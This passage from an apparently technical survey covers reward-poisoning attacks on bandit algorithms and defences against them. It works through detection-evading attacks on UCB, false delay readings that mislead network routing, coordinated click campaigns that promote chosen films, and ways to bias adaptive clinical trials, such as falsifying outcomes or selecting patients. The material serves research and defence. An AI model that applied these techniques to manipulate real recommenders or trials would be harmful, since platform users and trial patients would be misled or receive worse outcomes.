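the lowest value at which the new interval still touches the first one. As $n$ grows, this average approaches $r_1-\beta(1)$. The attacker can therefore put the article behind target B only if

$$r_1 - \mu(B) < \beta(1).$$

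When this holds, the attack works with high probability against UCB and against ε-greedy with a shrinking exploration rate, at a cost of order $\log T$. When $r_1$ exceeds B's average by more than $\beta(1)$, any attack that avoids the alarm very probably fails, either because it doesn't get the site to show B nearly all the time or because its cost grows in proportion to $T$.

The site's safety therefore depends on how long A's first reader stays. In the example, $\beta(1)$ is 0.31 minutes for $\delta = 0.05$, so the test protects A only if its first reader stays longer than 0.81 minutes. If reading times follow a normal distribution, this happens less than 2% of the time. If the first reader stays for 0.6 minutes and the site uses UCB, then by the theorem the attacker can limit A to about 29 of a million visits. If A's average reading time were 1 minute instead, the test would protect it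 about 97% of the time.

On a site that records clicks, the standard noise allowance of $\sigma = 0.5$ makes $\beta(1)$ at least 1.56. No single reward can exceed B's average by that much, so the condition for protection never holds. The stealthy attack may require averages below zero, which such a site would reject, but the attacker can use the zero-reward attack instead. All of A's intervals then contain zero, so the alarm never goes off.

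Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit for deterministic algorithms in general. It holds when $r_1$ exceeds the target's average by more than $2\beta(1)$ and the algorithm has low regret whenever averages stay near their true values. They also construct randomised algorithms that a stealthy attacker can manipulate almost every time, whatever the first reward is. These constructions do not show that Thompson sampling has the same weakness.

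The simulations used 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and 30 arms over 20,000, with noise of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$. The test detected the attack by Jun and colleagues with high probability, usually before the algorithm had chosen the target arm many times. The stealthy attack ran to the end undetected. In the ε-greedy experiments, the exploration schedule made every choice random for the first half of the shorter runs and the first three quarters of the longer ones, so these experiments provide little evidence about ordinary settings. The paper leaves open what a site should do after an alarm.

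### Accepting a small permanent loss

Zuo takes a third approach and lowers the target. Because a post-choice attacker can ruin any algorithm with low regret, Zuo asks only for a *competitive ratio* of $1-\varepsilon$, meaning that the true rewards satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t) \ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^* T - o(T).$$

If the best article has a click rate of 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the site may lose 5,000 clicks in every million visits indefinitely. Always showing an article with a 9.5% click rate would satisfy the guarantee. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because for every algorithm there is a fixed share of the reward that an attacker can destroy with changes that total $o(T)$.

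Zuo's first defence, the *smoothed myopic response*, shows each of the other articles with a fixed probability $\rho = \varepsilon/K$ and otherwise shows the one with the best average. This is ε-greedy with a constant exploration rate. An attacker with budget $C$ can hide a gap of $\Delta$ until the site has shown an article about $C/\Delta$ times. Random exploration reaches that count within about $C/(\rho\Delta)$ visits, which grows more slowly than $T$ whenever $C$ does.

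This can still take a long time. With two articles, $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and the usual click rates, an attacker who erases 1,000 clicks on A can keep B ahead for about 800,000 visits and make the site lose about 39,000 clicks. At Microsoft's exploration rate of 33%, the same attack would keep B ahead for only about 120,000 visits, but the site would show B more often afterwards.

The second defence comes from behavioural economics, where the *quantal response* describes people who usually, but not always, choose the best option. The probability of showing article $a$ is proportional to

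$$\exp\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{\hat\mu(a)}{\hat\mu^*}\right), \qquad \lambda = 2\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\hat\mu^*$ is the highest average on the site. With the same two articles and $\varepsilon$, B appears on 2.4% of visits when its average is half of A's, and on 32% when it is 90% of A's. Mistakes are therefore frequent only where they cost little. But if the attacker has reduced A's average to zero, A appears on only about one visit in 1,600, compared with one in 40 under the first defence. Recovery would then start much more slowly, although both defences have the same guarantee for long runs.

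Zuo tested them over 100,000 rounds on two arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker erased every reward from the better arm until reaching a budget of 1,000. In both cases, a learner that explored more found the better arm sooner but earned less total reward in the long run. The better arm must be tried about 3,300 times before its average passes 0.2 again, so a learner that tries it in 5% of rounds would take about two thirds of the experiment to recover.

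### What each approach requires

The table compares the three approaches for two articles with click rates of 10% and 5% over a million visits. It uses elimination for Secure-ETC and sets $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 5%.

| Approach | What the operator needs | Cost without an attack | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-ETC | True rewards on request | 46,400 checks and 1,160 clicks | No additional loss |
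| Homogeneity test | Fixed averages and a limit on the noise | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm | An alarm at best; constant changes pass |
| Smoothed myopic response | Valid rewards between 0 and 1 | About 1,250 clicks | About 39,000 clicks lost if the attacker erases 1,000 |

None of the three requires the operator to know the attacker's budget. The smoothed response is the easiest to adopt, but a large enough attack can last for the whole run. Whether verification is worthwhile depends on the price of a check and the length of the run. Under the zero-reward attack on UCB1, the site loses nearly 50,000 clicks in a million visits, so Secure-ETC is worthwhile only if a check costs less than the value of about one click. Over ten million visits, it prevents a loss nearly ten times as large with only 16% more checks, so each check can cost as much as the value of nine clicks.

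## Network routing and search ranking

The defences so far protect a learner that picks one article or advertisement at a time. A computer sending a packet through a network picks a path made of several links, and a search engine picks a list of results. Such learners usually have too many choices to try each one, so they apply what they learn from one choice to others that share parts with it. False feedback on one choice can then distort their estimates of many others.

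### Learning a path from its total delay

Suppose a sender reaches a destination through a relay. Links A and B lead to the relay, and links C and D lead from there to the destination, so the four paths are AC, AD, BC and BD. The average delays are 20 milliseconds on A, 10 on B, 40 on C and 30 on D.

A network with twenty stages in a row, each offering a choice of two links, has over a million paths. If Exp3 treated each path as an arm, its regret bound for a million packets would exceed the number of packets. *Adaptive routing with end-to-end feedback* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2004) instead uses the fact that a path's delay is the sum of its links' delays. The sender sees only the total delay of the path it used, not the delay of each link.

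Three measurements are enough in the example. The sender finds that AC takes 60 milliseconds and that AD and BC take 50 each. The delay of BD must then be

$$AD + BC - AC = 50 + 50 - 60 = 40.$$

BD is the fastest of the four paths, and the sender can infer this without trying it. With ten stages, the sender can calculate the delays of all 1,024 paths from measurements of 11.

Measuring some sets of paths gives more accurate estimates than measuring others. With three stages, the sender could measure the path through all the upper links and the three paths that replace one upper link with a lower one. To estimate the delay on the path through all the lower links, it would add the delays of those three paths and subtract twice the delay of the upper path, which doubles any error in the upper path's measurement. With ten stages, the same method would multiply that error by nine. If the sender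 in the three-stage network instead measures the upper path and the three paths with two lower links each, it can estimate the delay on every other path by adding and subtracting halves of the four measured delays.

Each path is a vector of zeros and ones that records which links it uses. Awerbuch and Kleinberg call a set of paths a *barycentric spanner* if every other path's vector is a sum of the set's vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Such a set always exists, because the set whose vectors enclose the largest volume is one. Replacing a path in that set with a new path multiplies the volume by the absolute value of the old path's multiplier in the sum for the new path. This value can't exceed 1, because the volume is already the largest possible. To save computation, the sender can allow multipliers between −2 and 2 and swap paths until no swap would more than double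 the volume.

The sender uses a small share of its packets, at random times, to measure these paths. It sends the rest along the path with the lowest estimated total delay, after adding random noise so that an adversary can't predict the choice. If the share is $\varepsilon$, the measurements add at most order $\varepsilon T$ to the regret, and errors in the estimates add order $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. The two are equal at $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the network. For a million packets, this share is about 1%. The defence by Di and Gu, which adds a bonus to Exp3-style estimates, also applies to this problem, because a path is an arm whose features are its links. Without tampering, the regret of this defence grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

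The guarantee allows delays to change arbitrarily, as long as they don't depend on the sender's random choices. Awerbuch and Kleinberg's second algorithm puts a separate learner at each node and also handles an adversary who reacts to earlier choices. Both algorithms compare the sender with the best single path according to the delays it observes, so they have the same weakness as Exp3. If an attacker adds 50 milliseconds to every reading of AD and BC, the sender calculates 140 milliseconds for BD, even though the attacker hasn't touched any packets on that path. The sender then chooses AC and loses 20 milliseconds per packet. The attacker only has to alter the readings from the two measured paths, which come from less than 1% of all packets.

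### Relays that drop packets

In an ad hoc wireless network, devices forward each other's packets without fixed infrastructure, so an attacker can join as a relay. In *ODSBR*, Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues consider relays that drop, invent, alter or misdirect packets, acting alone or together.

The sender relies on an acknowledgement to learn whether a packet arrived, and the acknowledgement travels back through the same kind of relays. A relay that dropped every packet and forged the acknowledgements would have a perfect record. To prevent this, the destination can authenticate each acknowledgement with a key that the relays don't have. A hostile relay can still drop a genuine acknowledgement, which makes the sender count a delivered packet as lost. Authentication therefore stops a relay from making its path look better than it is, but not from making it look worse. In the attacks on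 UCB, making the alternatives look worse was also the method that took less manipulation, but in routing the attacker needs a relay on each path it wants to discredit.

In 2005, Awerbuch, Holmer, Rubens and Robert Kleinberg presented a protocol that learns routes under attack by an adaptive adversary. It aims for throughput close to that of the best available route. They proved how quickly it converges and tested it in preliminary simulations. Such a model lets a single adversary control all the hostile relays, so colluding relays need no separate treatment.

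ODSBR, which the same three developed with Reza Curtmola and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, searches for the link where packets are being lost. When losses on a path become too high, the sender also asks a relay halfway along for acknowledgements. If that relay confirms a packet and the destination does not, the fault is in the second half of the path, and the sender next asks a relay in the middle of that half. On a path with eight links, three such steps isolate one link. The sender then raises that link's weight and looks for the route with the lowest total weight. It penalises the link rather than either relay because it can't tell which of the two relays is at fault.

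A hostile relay with many neighbours can spoil many links, and the sender has to discover the bad links one at a time. In *Dynamics of learning algorithms for the On-Demand Secure Byzantine Routing protocol*, Awerbuch, Cole and colleagues (2006) tried weighting relays as well as links, so that all the losses around a relay count against it. They found this especially helpful against colluding relays.

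Navigation services have a similar problem with false traffic reports. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) treats it as a game between an attacker and a detector, not as a bandit problem.

### When an attacker can promote a path

A sender that measures each link on its path separately receives *semi-bandit feedback*. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows when an attacker can mislead such a learner. The paper calls each link a *base arm* and each path a *super arm*. The attack cost is the number of link readings the attacker alters.

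Suppose the sender also has a direct link, E, to the destination, with a delay of 35 milliseconds, and that every link's delay must be between 0 and 100 milliseconds. The attacker wants the sender to use AC. Whenever the sender uses B, D or E, the attacker reports a delay of 100 milliseconds for that link, and does not alter the delays for A and C.

| Path | True delay (ms) | Delay the sender sees (ms) |
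|---|---|---|
| AC (target) | 60 | 60 |
| AD | 50 | 120 |
| BC | 50 | 140 |
| BD | 40 | 200 |
| E | 35 | 100 |

AC now looks faster than every other path by at least 40 milliseconds. A low-regret learner soon uses it almost all the time, so the attacker has little left to alter.

If A took 50 milliseconds and C took 70, the attack would fail, because AC would take 120 and the attacker can't report more than 100 for E. To make AC look faster, the attacker would have to falsify the readings from A or C on nearly every packet.

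Balasubramanian and colleagues express this condition as a gap. For a target $S$ with expected reward $r_S(\mu)$, where $\mu$ lists the true averages of the parts, it is

$$\Delta_S = r_S(\mu) - \max_{S' \ne S} r_{S'}(\mu \odot \mathcal{O}_S).$$

The last term is the reward of the best alternative after the attacker has set to zero (or, for delays, to the highest value) every part that $S$ does not reveal. The problem is attackable if the gap is positive and not if it is negative. The gap is 40 in the first example and −20 in the second. As with articles that share a single set of weights, true data about the target limits how the attacker can misrepresent the alternatives.

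Their definition of attackable is stricter than the usual one because it requires the attack cost to grow at most polynomially with the number of parts. An attacker could treat every path as a separate arm and use the attacks on ordinary bandits, but the cost might then grow exponentially with the number of links. Their attack on CUCB, which gives each part a UCB index and chooses the best combination, meets the stricter definition, and its cost grows only as $\log T$.

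The gap is never negative when the learner chooses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every node. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so any other tree must replace a link in the target tree with one that the attacker can report at the maximum weight. The gap is also never negative for ranked lists in which the user clicks on at most one item, or when the learner chooses a fixed number of people to reach as many others as possible. Only the shortest-path problem has a gap that can be positive or negative, because paths can have different numbers of links.

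Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the attack on part of a network of Flickr users with 1,892 nodes and 7,052 links, using connection strengths as link costs. When target paths were chosen at random, the number of times the learner used the target grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the attack cost grew more slowly. When they constructed targets with negative gaps, the learner hardly ever used the target, and the attack cost grew in proportion to the number of rounds. In one such case, the target path had three links with a total cost above 2, while a shortcut had two links that each cost at most 1.

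### Attackers who do not know the averages

An attacker on an ordinary bandit can estimate the average rewards during the attack. When the learner chooses combinations of parts, this can require prohibitive resources, as Balasubramanian and colleagues show with an artificial example. The example has $n$ pairs of parts, $a_j$ and $b_j$, and the attacker wants the learner to choose any one of $n$ targets. Target $j$ uses and reveals only pair $j$.

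Each $b_j$ has an average of $1-\varepsilon$, and each $a_j$ has an average of $1-2\varepsilon$, except one with an average of 1. Besides the targets, there is a safe choice that always returns $2-2\varepsilon$ and reveals nothing, and a large choice that reveals all the $b_j$ and returns their sum plus $1-\varepsilon$. Only the target with the exceptional $a_j$ can beat the safe choice, because its reward averages $2-\varepsilon$, while the other targets average $2-3\varepsilon$.

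An attacker who knows which pair is exceptional succeeds by setting all the other parts to zero. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to make the learner try the targets in turn. While the learner is trying target 1, the attacker must keep every other $b_j$ close to zero, or the learner would switch to the large choice. To move on to target 2, the attacker has to raise the average of $b_2$ from near 0 to near 1. It can do this only when the learner makes the large choice, which the learner must do about $1/\varepsilon$ times. Each time, the learner also observes $b_3$, which must still be close to zero. These low observations make the average of $b_3$ harder to raise later, so preparing target 3 takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tenth target would take on the order of a billion rounds.

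The example shows only that knowing the averages can matter. Attacks on spanning trees and rankings rarely require this knowledge, because almost any target works. An attacker who wants to promote a path may not know whether its gap is positive, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open how to attack in that case.

### How people click on a list

A search engine or shop that shows a list of items needs a model of how people read it, and most work uses one of two such models. In both, the list has $s$ places, and each of $K$ items has an attraction probability $w_a$, the chance that someone who looks at the item clicks on it.

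In the *cascade model*, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. If three items have attraction probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, the chance of a click somewhere on the list is

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 49.6\%.$$

The user looks at the third item on only 56% of visits. The learner records a 1 for the item the user clicked and a 0 for each item above it. It records nothing for the items below it, because the user never looked at them.

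In the *position-based model*, the user looks at place $i$ with probability $p_i$, whatever the other items are, and can click on several items. If $p_1$ is 95%, an item with an attraction probability of 30% is clicked 28.5% of the time when shown first. The user may not have seen an item that gets no click, so the learner has to correct for the item's position.

CascadeUCB1 and PBM-UCB adapt UCB to the cascade model and the position-based model, respectively. Both calculate an index for every item and fill the list with the highest-index items.

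In the cascade model, erasing a click changes the feedback for more than one item. Suppose a rival is in first place, the attacker's target is in third, and the user clicks on the rival. If the attacker erases the click, the feedback implies that the user looked at all three items and liked none, so the learner records a 0 for each, including the target. If the attacker moves the click to the target, the learner records a 1 for the target and a 0 for each of the two items above it.

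Jinhang Zuo and co-authors (not the Zuo whose attack on UCB appears above) published the first attacks on both algorithms in 2023. Their attacker sees each list and the clicks on it before altering the feedback. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) reports that these attacks place the target in all but $o(T)$ of the lists with only $o(T)$ alterations. But the attacker has to watch every round and do a lot of computation.

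### Promoting films without seeing other people's clicks

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed two attacks that a group of users could carry out by coordinating their clicks. Group members see the lists on their own screens but not how other users respond. The researchers suggest that ordinary people might use such an attack to promote socially valuable content that attracts few clicks. Both attacks adapt Xu and colleagues' three-phase attack on ordinary bandits.

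Against CascadeUCB1, the attack is called CascadeOFA. The group first clicks on nothing for

$$C_1 = K\left\lceil \frac{\alpha \log T}{s\,w^2} \right\rceil$$

rounds, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the learner's bonus and $w$ is slightly below both $1/s$ and the lowest attraction probability among the items it wants on the list. It then clicks on these items one after another, because the cascade model allows only one click per round. After that it stops.

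A test of this attack used MovieLens ratings, with ten films, three places and 500,000 rounds. The aim was to promote the films ranked fourth, seventh and tenth in attractiveness, which made $w$ about 0.08. The attack took 11,265 rounds, or 2.3% of the total. With the usual $\alpha$ of 1.5, the formulas give exactly this number of rounds, made up of 10,260 without clicks and 1,005 with false clicks.

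During the first phase, each film collects 3,078 zeros, just enough to keep its bonus, $\sqrt{1.5\log T/3078}$, below 0.08 until the end of the run. During the second, each target film gets about 335 clicks, which raises its average to at least 8%. The other seven films then have an average of zero and an index below 0.08, so they can't return to the list. Each target film attracts slightly more than 8% of genuine viewers, which keeps its average above that level.

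In the experiment, the three target films received most of the recommendations, averaged over 50 runs. The researchers also tried simply clicking on the targets from the start, with the same number of manipulated rounds, but this did not produce lasting regret. The learner probably showed the other films too rarely for their bonuses to shrink, so it tried them again after the attack.

PBMOFA, the attack on PBM-UCB, has the same phases but imitates how people read in the position-based model. In the second phase, the group looks at position $i$ with probability $p_i$ and clicks on every target it sees. In the MovieLens experiment, PBMOFA took 12,811 rounds to promote the three least attractive films. Both attacks have costs of order $\log T$.

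These figures assume that the group supplies all the feedback at the start. If genuine viewers made one visit in twenty during the first phase, a film that attracts half of them would keep an average of about 2.5%. Its index would be about 0.105, high enough to replace a target with an attraction probability of 8%. Unpopular targets require a much longer attack, because $C_1$ grows as $1/w^2$. For a film that attracts just over 2% of viewers, the first phase alone would take about 164,000 rounds, a third of the whole run.

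### Rankings that tolerate false clicks

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, adapted the elimination procedures from the click-fraud example. Their learner drops an item from place $k$ once $k$ other items are clearly better. On a list with three places, one clearly better item rules an item out of first place, and three remove it from the list. When the corruption budget $C$ is unknown, their algorithm CascadeRAC uses parallel layers like those of Lykouris and colleagues. Its regret bound again multiplies $C$ by several factors, including $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in attraction between an item that belongs on the list and one that doesn't.

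Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, replaced this product with a sum. Their algorithm, M²UCB-V, has regret of order

$$KC + \frac{K \log T}{\Delta}.$$

With ten items, three places, $\Delta = 0.1$, $C = 100$ and 40,000 rounds, this is about 2,000, ignoring constant factors. The bound for CascadeRAC is about 35 million, far more than the number of rounds.

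M²UCB-V differs from CascadeUCB1 in three ways. The first is how it calculates averages. It divides an item's click records into blocks and takes the median of each, which is 1 if more than half the records in the block are clicks and 0 otherwise. It then averages the medians. For a true click rate $p$ and blocks of odd size $b$, this average estimates

$$q_b(p) = \sum_{r=(b+1)/2}^{b} \binom{b}{r} p^r (1-p)^{b-r}$$

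instead of $p$, so the algorithm works backwards from $q_b$ to $p$. With blocks of five and a click rate of 30%, about 16.3% of blocks have a majority of clicks, and the algorithm converts 16.3% back to 30%.

Ghaffari and colleagues say that the medians filter out corrupted records. This is plausible when the false records are concentrated in a few blocks, but not when they are scattered at random. If scattered false clicks raise the recorded click rate from 30% to 35%, the share of five-record blocks with a majority of clicks rises to 23.5%. The algorithm converts this to a click rate of 35%, the same as an ordinary average would give. The method also loses information when clicks are rare. At a click rate of 10%, fewer than 1% of blocks have a majority of clicks, so 1,000 records would contain only about two such blocks.

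The second change is to the bonus, which is

$$A\sqrt{\frac{\hat v \log t}{n}} + \frac{B\log t}{n}, \qquad \hat v = \hat\mu(1-\hat\mu),$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated click rate, $n$ is the number of times a user has looked at the item, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Clicks vary less when they are rare, so an unpopular item needs a smaller allowance for chance. At a click rate of 5%, the square-root term is only 44% as large as at 50%.

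Third, the algorithm doesn't need to be given $C$. A simpler version that is given $C$ starts by putting each item in first place $10C$ times, so that false results can make up at most about a tenth of its early record. M²UCB-V adds a selection procedure based on Wei and co-authors (2022) to adjust to an unknown budget.

The formal models of Xie and colleagues and Ghaffari and colleagues let the attacker see the list before changing the clicks, but their guarantees for an unknown budget can hold only for pre-choice corruption. A list with one place is an ordinary bandit, and with an attack budget of order $\log T$, the formula for M²UCB-V would bound the regret at the same order. He and colleagues proved a limit that rules this out for post-choice attacks.

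Ghaffari and colleagues tested M²UCB-V on data from Yelp (local businesses), MovieLens (films) and LastFM (music), with many levels of corruption and with none. The table gives their results for representative experiments after 40,000 rounds.

| Compared with | Type of algorithm | Reduction in regret with M²UCB-V |
|---|---|---|
| CascadeRAC | Elimination in parallel layers | 91.60% |
| CascadeUCB-V | UCB with variance-based bonuses, no protection | 97.35% |
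| CascadeCBARBAR | BARBAR adapted to ranked lists | 98.41% |
| FTRL | Designed for both random and hostile rewards | 99.60% |

CascadeRAC therefore had about 12 times the regret of M²UCB-V. CascadeCBARBAR did worse, even though its bound multiplies $C$ by the number of places on the list rather than the number of items. Ghaffari and colleagues attribute this to its long epochs, which delay updates, whereas M²UCB-V updates after every round.

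The guarantee would offer little protection against an attack as large as the one on MovieLens. With ten films and $C = 11{,}265$, $KC$ is about 113,000 lost clicks in a run of 500,000 rounds, before constants. The version that is given $C$ would need more than 1.1 million rounds for its initial showings alone.

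## Adaptive clinical trials

Most clinical trials fix each patient's chance of receiving each treatment in advance. *Response-adaptive randomisation* instead uses the outcomes of earlier patients to change that chance for later ones, usually so that more people get the treatment that seems to work better. An attack on a website can span a million visits, whereas a trial may have a few hundred patients, or only a dozen, and their outcomes can take months to arrive.

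Adaptive clinical trials are Thompson's original bandit problem. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) describes two goals: identifying the best treatment and treating the patients in the trial as well as possible. It simulates trials of 148 patients in which the standard treatment works for 30% of patients and a new one works for 50%. *Power* is the probability that the trial detects this difference.

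| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling (damped) | 69% | 65 | 80% |
| UCB | 72% | 66 | 80% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70 | 36% |

The Gittins index is a score that combines a treatment's record so far with the value of learning more about it. Each patient gets the treatment with the highest score. Only about 19 of the 148 patients got the standard treatment, too few for a reliable comparison.

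Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet used a bandit model in an actual trial. Methods related to Thompson sampling have since become better known in medicine. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists several trials that used them in their designs, including I-SPY 2 for breast cancer and REMAP-CAP for pneumonia. Such trials remain rare. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) attributes the reluctance to run them to concerns about power, statistical analysis and regulatory approval.

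Villar and colleagues also mention the risk of an unscrupulous sponsor cherry-picking patients, but they describe no actual case. The manipulations below are hypothetical.

### The ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. *Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure* (Bartlett, Dillon and Zwischenberger, 1985) reports a trial of ECMO in newborns with respiratory failure. Eleven infants received ECMO and survived, and one received conventional treatment and died.

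The trial used the *randomised play-the-winner* rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn that contains balls for each treatment. The researchers draw a ball, give the infant that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, they add one for the other treatment.

Assume that the urn started with one ball of each kind and that the second infant was the one who received conventional treatment. The first infant then had an even chance of ECMO and survived, which left two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second infant had a one in three chance of conventional treatment and died, which made it three to one. Every later survival added another ECMO ball, so the probability that the next ten infants would all receive ECMO was

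$$\frac34 \cdot \frac45 \cdots \frac{12}{13} = \frac{3}{13} \approx 23\%.$$

Now suppose someone had recorded the first infant's survival as a death. The urn would have held one ECMO ball and two conventional ones. If the second infant had still received conventional treatment and died, the balls would have been level at two each, and the same probability would have been

$$\frac24 \cdot \frac35 \cdots \frac{11}{13} = \frac{1}{26} \approx 4\%.$$

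Recording the second infant's death as a survival would have left the urn in the same state.

If every infant on ECMO survived and every infant on conventional treatment died, an average of 1.7 of the last eleven infants would receive conventional treatment with honest records. The false report about the first infant would double this to 3.4. The same false report about the eleventh infant would affect only the twelfth, raising that infant's chance of conventional treatment from 1 in 13 to 2 in 13.

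The 1985 trial convinced few critics because only one patient received conventional treatment. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that in a second trial, in Boston, 28 of 29 infants survived on ECMO, compared with 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. A later review of four trials found survival rates of 77% with ECMO and 44% with conventional treatment. The urn had assigned more patients to the better treatment, but Robertson and colleagues say the 1985 trial is still a leading argument against adaptive randomisation.

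### False outcomes

Hospital staff who misreport outcomes are in much the same position as someone who alters clicks. If they know which treatment each patient received, they can carry out a post-choice attack. In a blinded trial they don't know this even when they record the outcome, so they can't falsify the two treatments' results differently, as even a pre-choice manipulator can. For example, if they record a random fifth of all successes as failures, success rates of 50% and 30% become 40% and 24%, and the better treatment stays ahead.

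The theorems on attack cost are also weak for samples this small. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a margin of 0.3, Jun and colleagues' formula for UCB guarantees only that at most 127 of 148 patients will be assigned to an arm other than the attacker's target.

Some trial rules also never concentrate on one treatment as strongly as UCB. With success rates of 50% and 30%, a play-the-winner urn gives the better treatment to only about 58% of patients in the long run, because each treatment's failures keep adding balls for the other. To send nearly everyone to the worse treatment, an attacker would have to hide nearly all of that treatment's failures, which means falsifying about 70% of all outcomes. The urn resists this attack because it keeps giving many patients the worse treatment even when nobody tampers.

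The damped version of Thompson sampling gives less weight to early results. It raises the probability that each treatment is the best to the power $c = t/2T$, where $t$ is the number of patients so far and $T$ the planned total, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that, based on the records, the new treatment has a 90% probability of being better than the standard one. A tenth of the way through the trial, the next patient's chance of getting it is only 53%, and by the end it is 75%. A few false outcomes at the start therefore have little effect on which treatments patients get before accurate ones arrive. An attacker also has less to influence when outcomes take a long time to come in, since most patients may already have been treated by then.

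A sponsor probably cares more about the trial's conclusion than about who gets which treatment. Suppose 74 patients receive each treatment and 22 recover in each group. If ten failures on the new treatment were recorded as successes, its result would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Falsifying outcomes this way works just as well in a trial with fixed allocation. Auditing outcomes against medical records would help in both kinds of trial, just as verifying rewards helps protect a bandit algorithm.

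### Choosing patients and honest drift

Someone who controls which patients enter a trial can bias its results without falsifying any outcomes. Under a deterministic rule such as the Gittins index, anyone with access to the results can work out which treatment the next patient will receive. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and on either one healthier patients recover 50% of the time and sicker patients 30%. An investigator who enrols a healthier patient whenever the new treatment is next, and a sicker one otherwise, would make the new treatment look 20 percentage points better, and an audit would find every outcome correct.

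Randomisation makes this harder, but an investigator can still exploit changes in the odds of assignment. If the new treatment goes to 75% of patients in the first half of the trial and 25% in the second, the investigator can enrol healthier patients first and sicker ones later. With halves of equal size, the recorded recovery rates are 45% for the new treatment and 35% for the other. If the odds stayed the same, both treatments would get the same mix of patients and this trick would fail.

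In this manipulation, the investigator changes which person receives the treatment. Bandit models of false rewards do not describe it, because the outcomes are real. Models of attacks on a recommender's features do not describe it either, because those attacks falsify the description of a reader but leave the reader unchanged.

Changes in the patient population can produce the same pattern without any manipulation. If general care improves during a trial, later patients do better on either treatment, and the algorithm assigns more of them to a treatment that got ahead by luck. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of 100 patients in which outcomes on two equally good treatments improved by up to 24 percentage points over the trial. The false positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% under a rule designed to benefit patients in the trial, but stayed just above 5% under a rule that minimises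 failures for a given power.

Comparing patients only with others who entered at about the same time corrects for drift, though the trial may then need more patients. It would also expose an investigator who enrols healthier patients in the first half of the trial, but would not help against someone who can predict individual allocations.

### Leaked results and missing patients

An investigator who sees interim results can tell which treatment is likely to be assigned next. In models of bandit attacks, the attacker usually has this information from the start or collects it during the attack, so the models include no separate step for a leak. In an adaptive trial, the allocations themselves can leak the interim results, because staff who see that nearly all recent patients received the new treatment can infer that it is ahead.

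Staff can also bias a trial without falsifying anything if they make less effort to trace patients who did badly. If a treatment works for 30% of patients and the hospital loses track of half the failures, the recorded success rate is 46%. The models of altered rewards don't cover this directly because they assume that every choice returns a result. The missing results also make the estimate of the treatment's success rate more uncertain. Robertson and colleagues cite a study in which Bayesian adaptive rules assigned more patients to the treatment with missing outcomes, even though those outcomes were lost at random.

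Filling the gaps with the average of the known outcomes largely solved that problem. It would not correct selective losses, because the average would still be 46%. Counting every missing patient as a failure would restore the true 30%, but it would let someone make a rival treatment look worse by losing records of its successes, much as dropped click reports became zeros in Microsoft's news service. Reporting successes promptly and failures late biases allocation during the trial, and it is harder to notice because the record is complete at the end.

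### How much contamination can hide

Many trials are designed to find the best treatment rather than to maximise successes during the trial. In bandit theory this is called *best-arm identification*. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) study this problem when each record has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being false and the false value can be anything. They distinguish a *prescient* manipulator, who knows all the true outcomes but can change only a random selection of records, from a *malicious* one, who can also choose which records to change based on their true values.

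Their results concern medians, because a few extreme values can move an average arbitrarily far. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, a prescient manipulator can move the recorded median to anywhere between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the true distribution. A malicious one can move it to anywhere between the 40th and 60th. More patients do not reduce this error. If $U_*$ is the largest such error for the best treatment and $U_a$ the largest for treatment $a$, the useful difference between them is the *effective gap*

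$$\tilde\Delta_a = \Delta(a) - (U_* + U_a),$$

where $\Delta(a)$ is the true gap between their medians. Altschuler and colleagues prove that the number of patients needed is of order $\sum_a 1/\tilde\Delta_a^2$ over the inferior treatments, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better in general. If an effective gap is zero or negative, contamination can make the two recorded medians equal, and no method can reliably tell which treatment is better.

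If two treatments have success rates of 50% and 30% and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, a prescient manipulator can lower the first rate to 45% and raise the second to 37%. This shrinks the gap from 20 points to 8, so the trial needs about six times as many patients to tell the treatments apart. A malicious manipulator can make both rates 40% by changing only successes on the better treatment and only failures on the worse one.

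To find the best median, Altschuler and colleagues adapt the elimination procedure used against click fraud. Their version starts with a minimum number of patients on each treatment and needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. Some faster elimination methods can't be adapted this way. They may discard the best treatment as long as a nearly equal one remains, and under contamination the errors from successive replacements add up.

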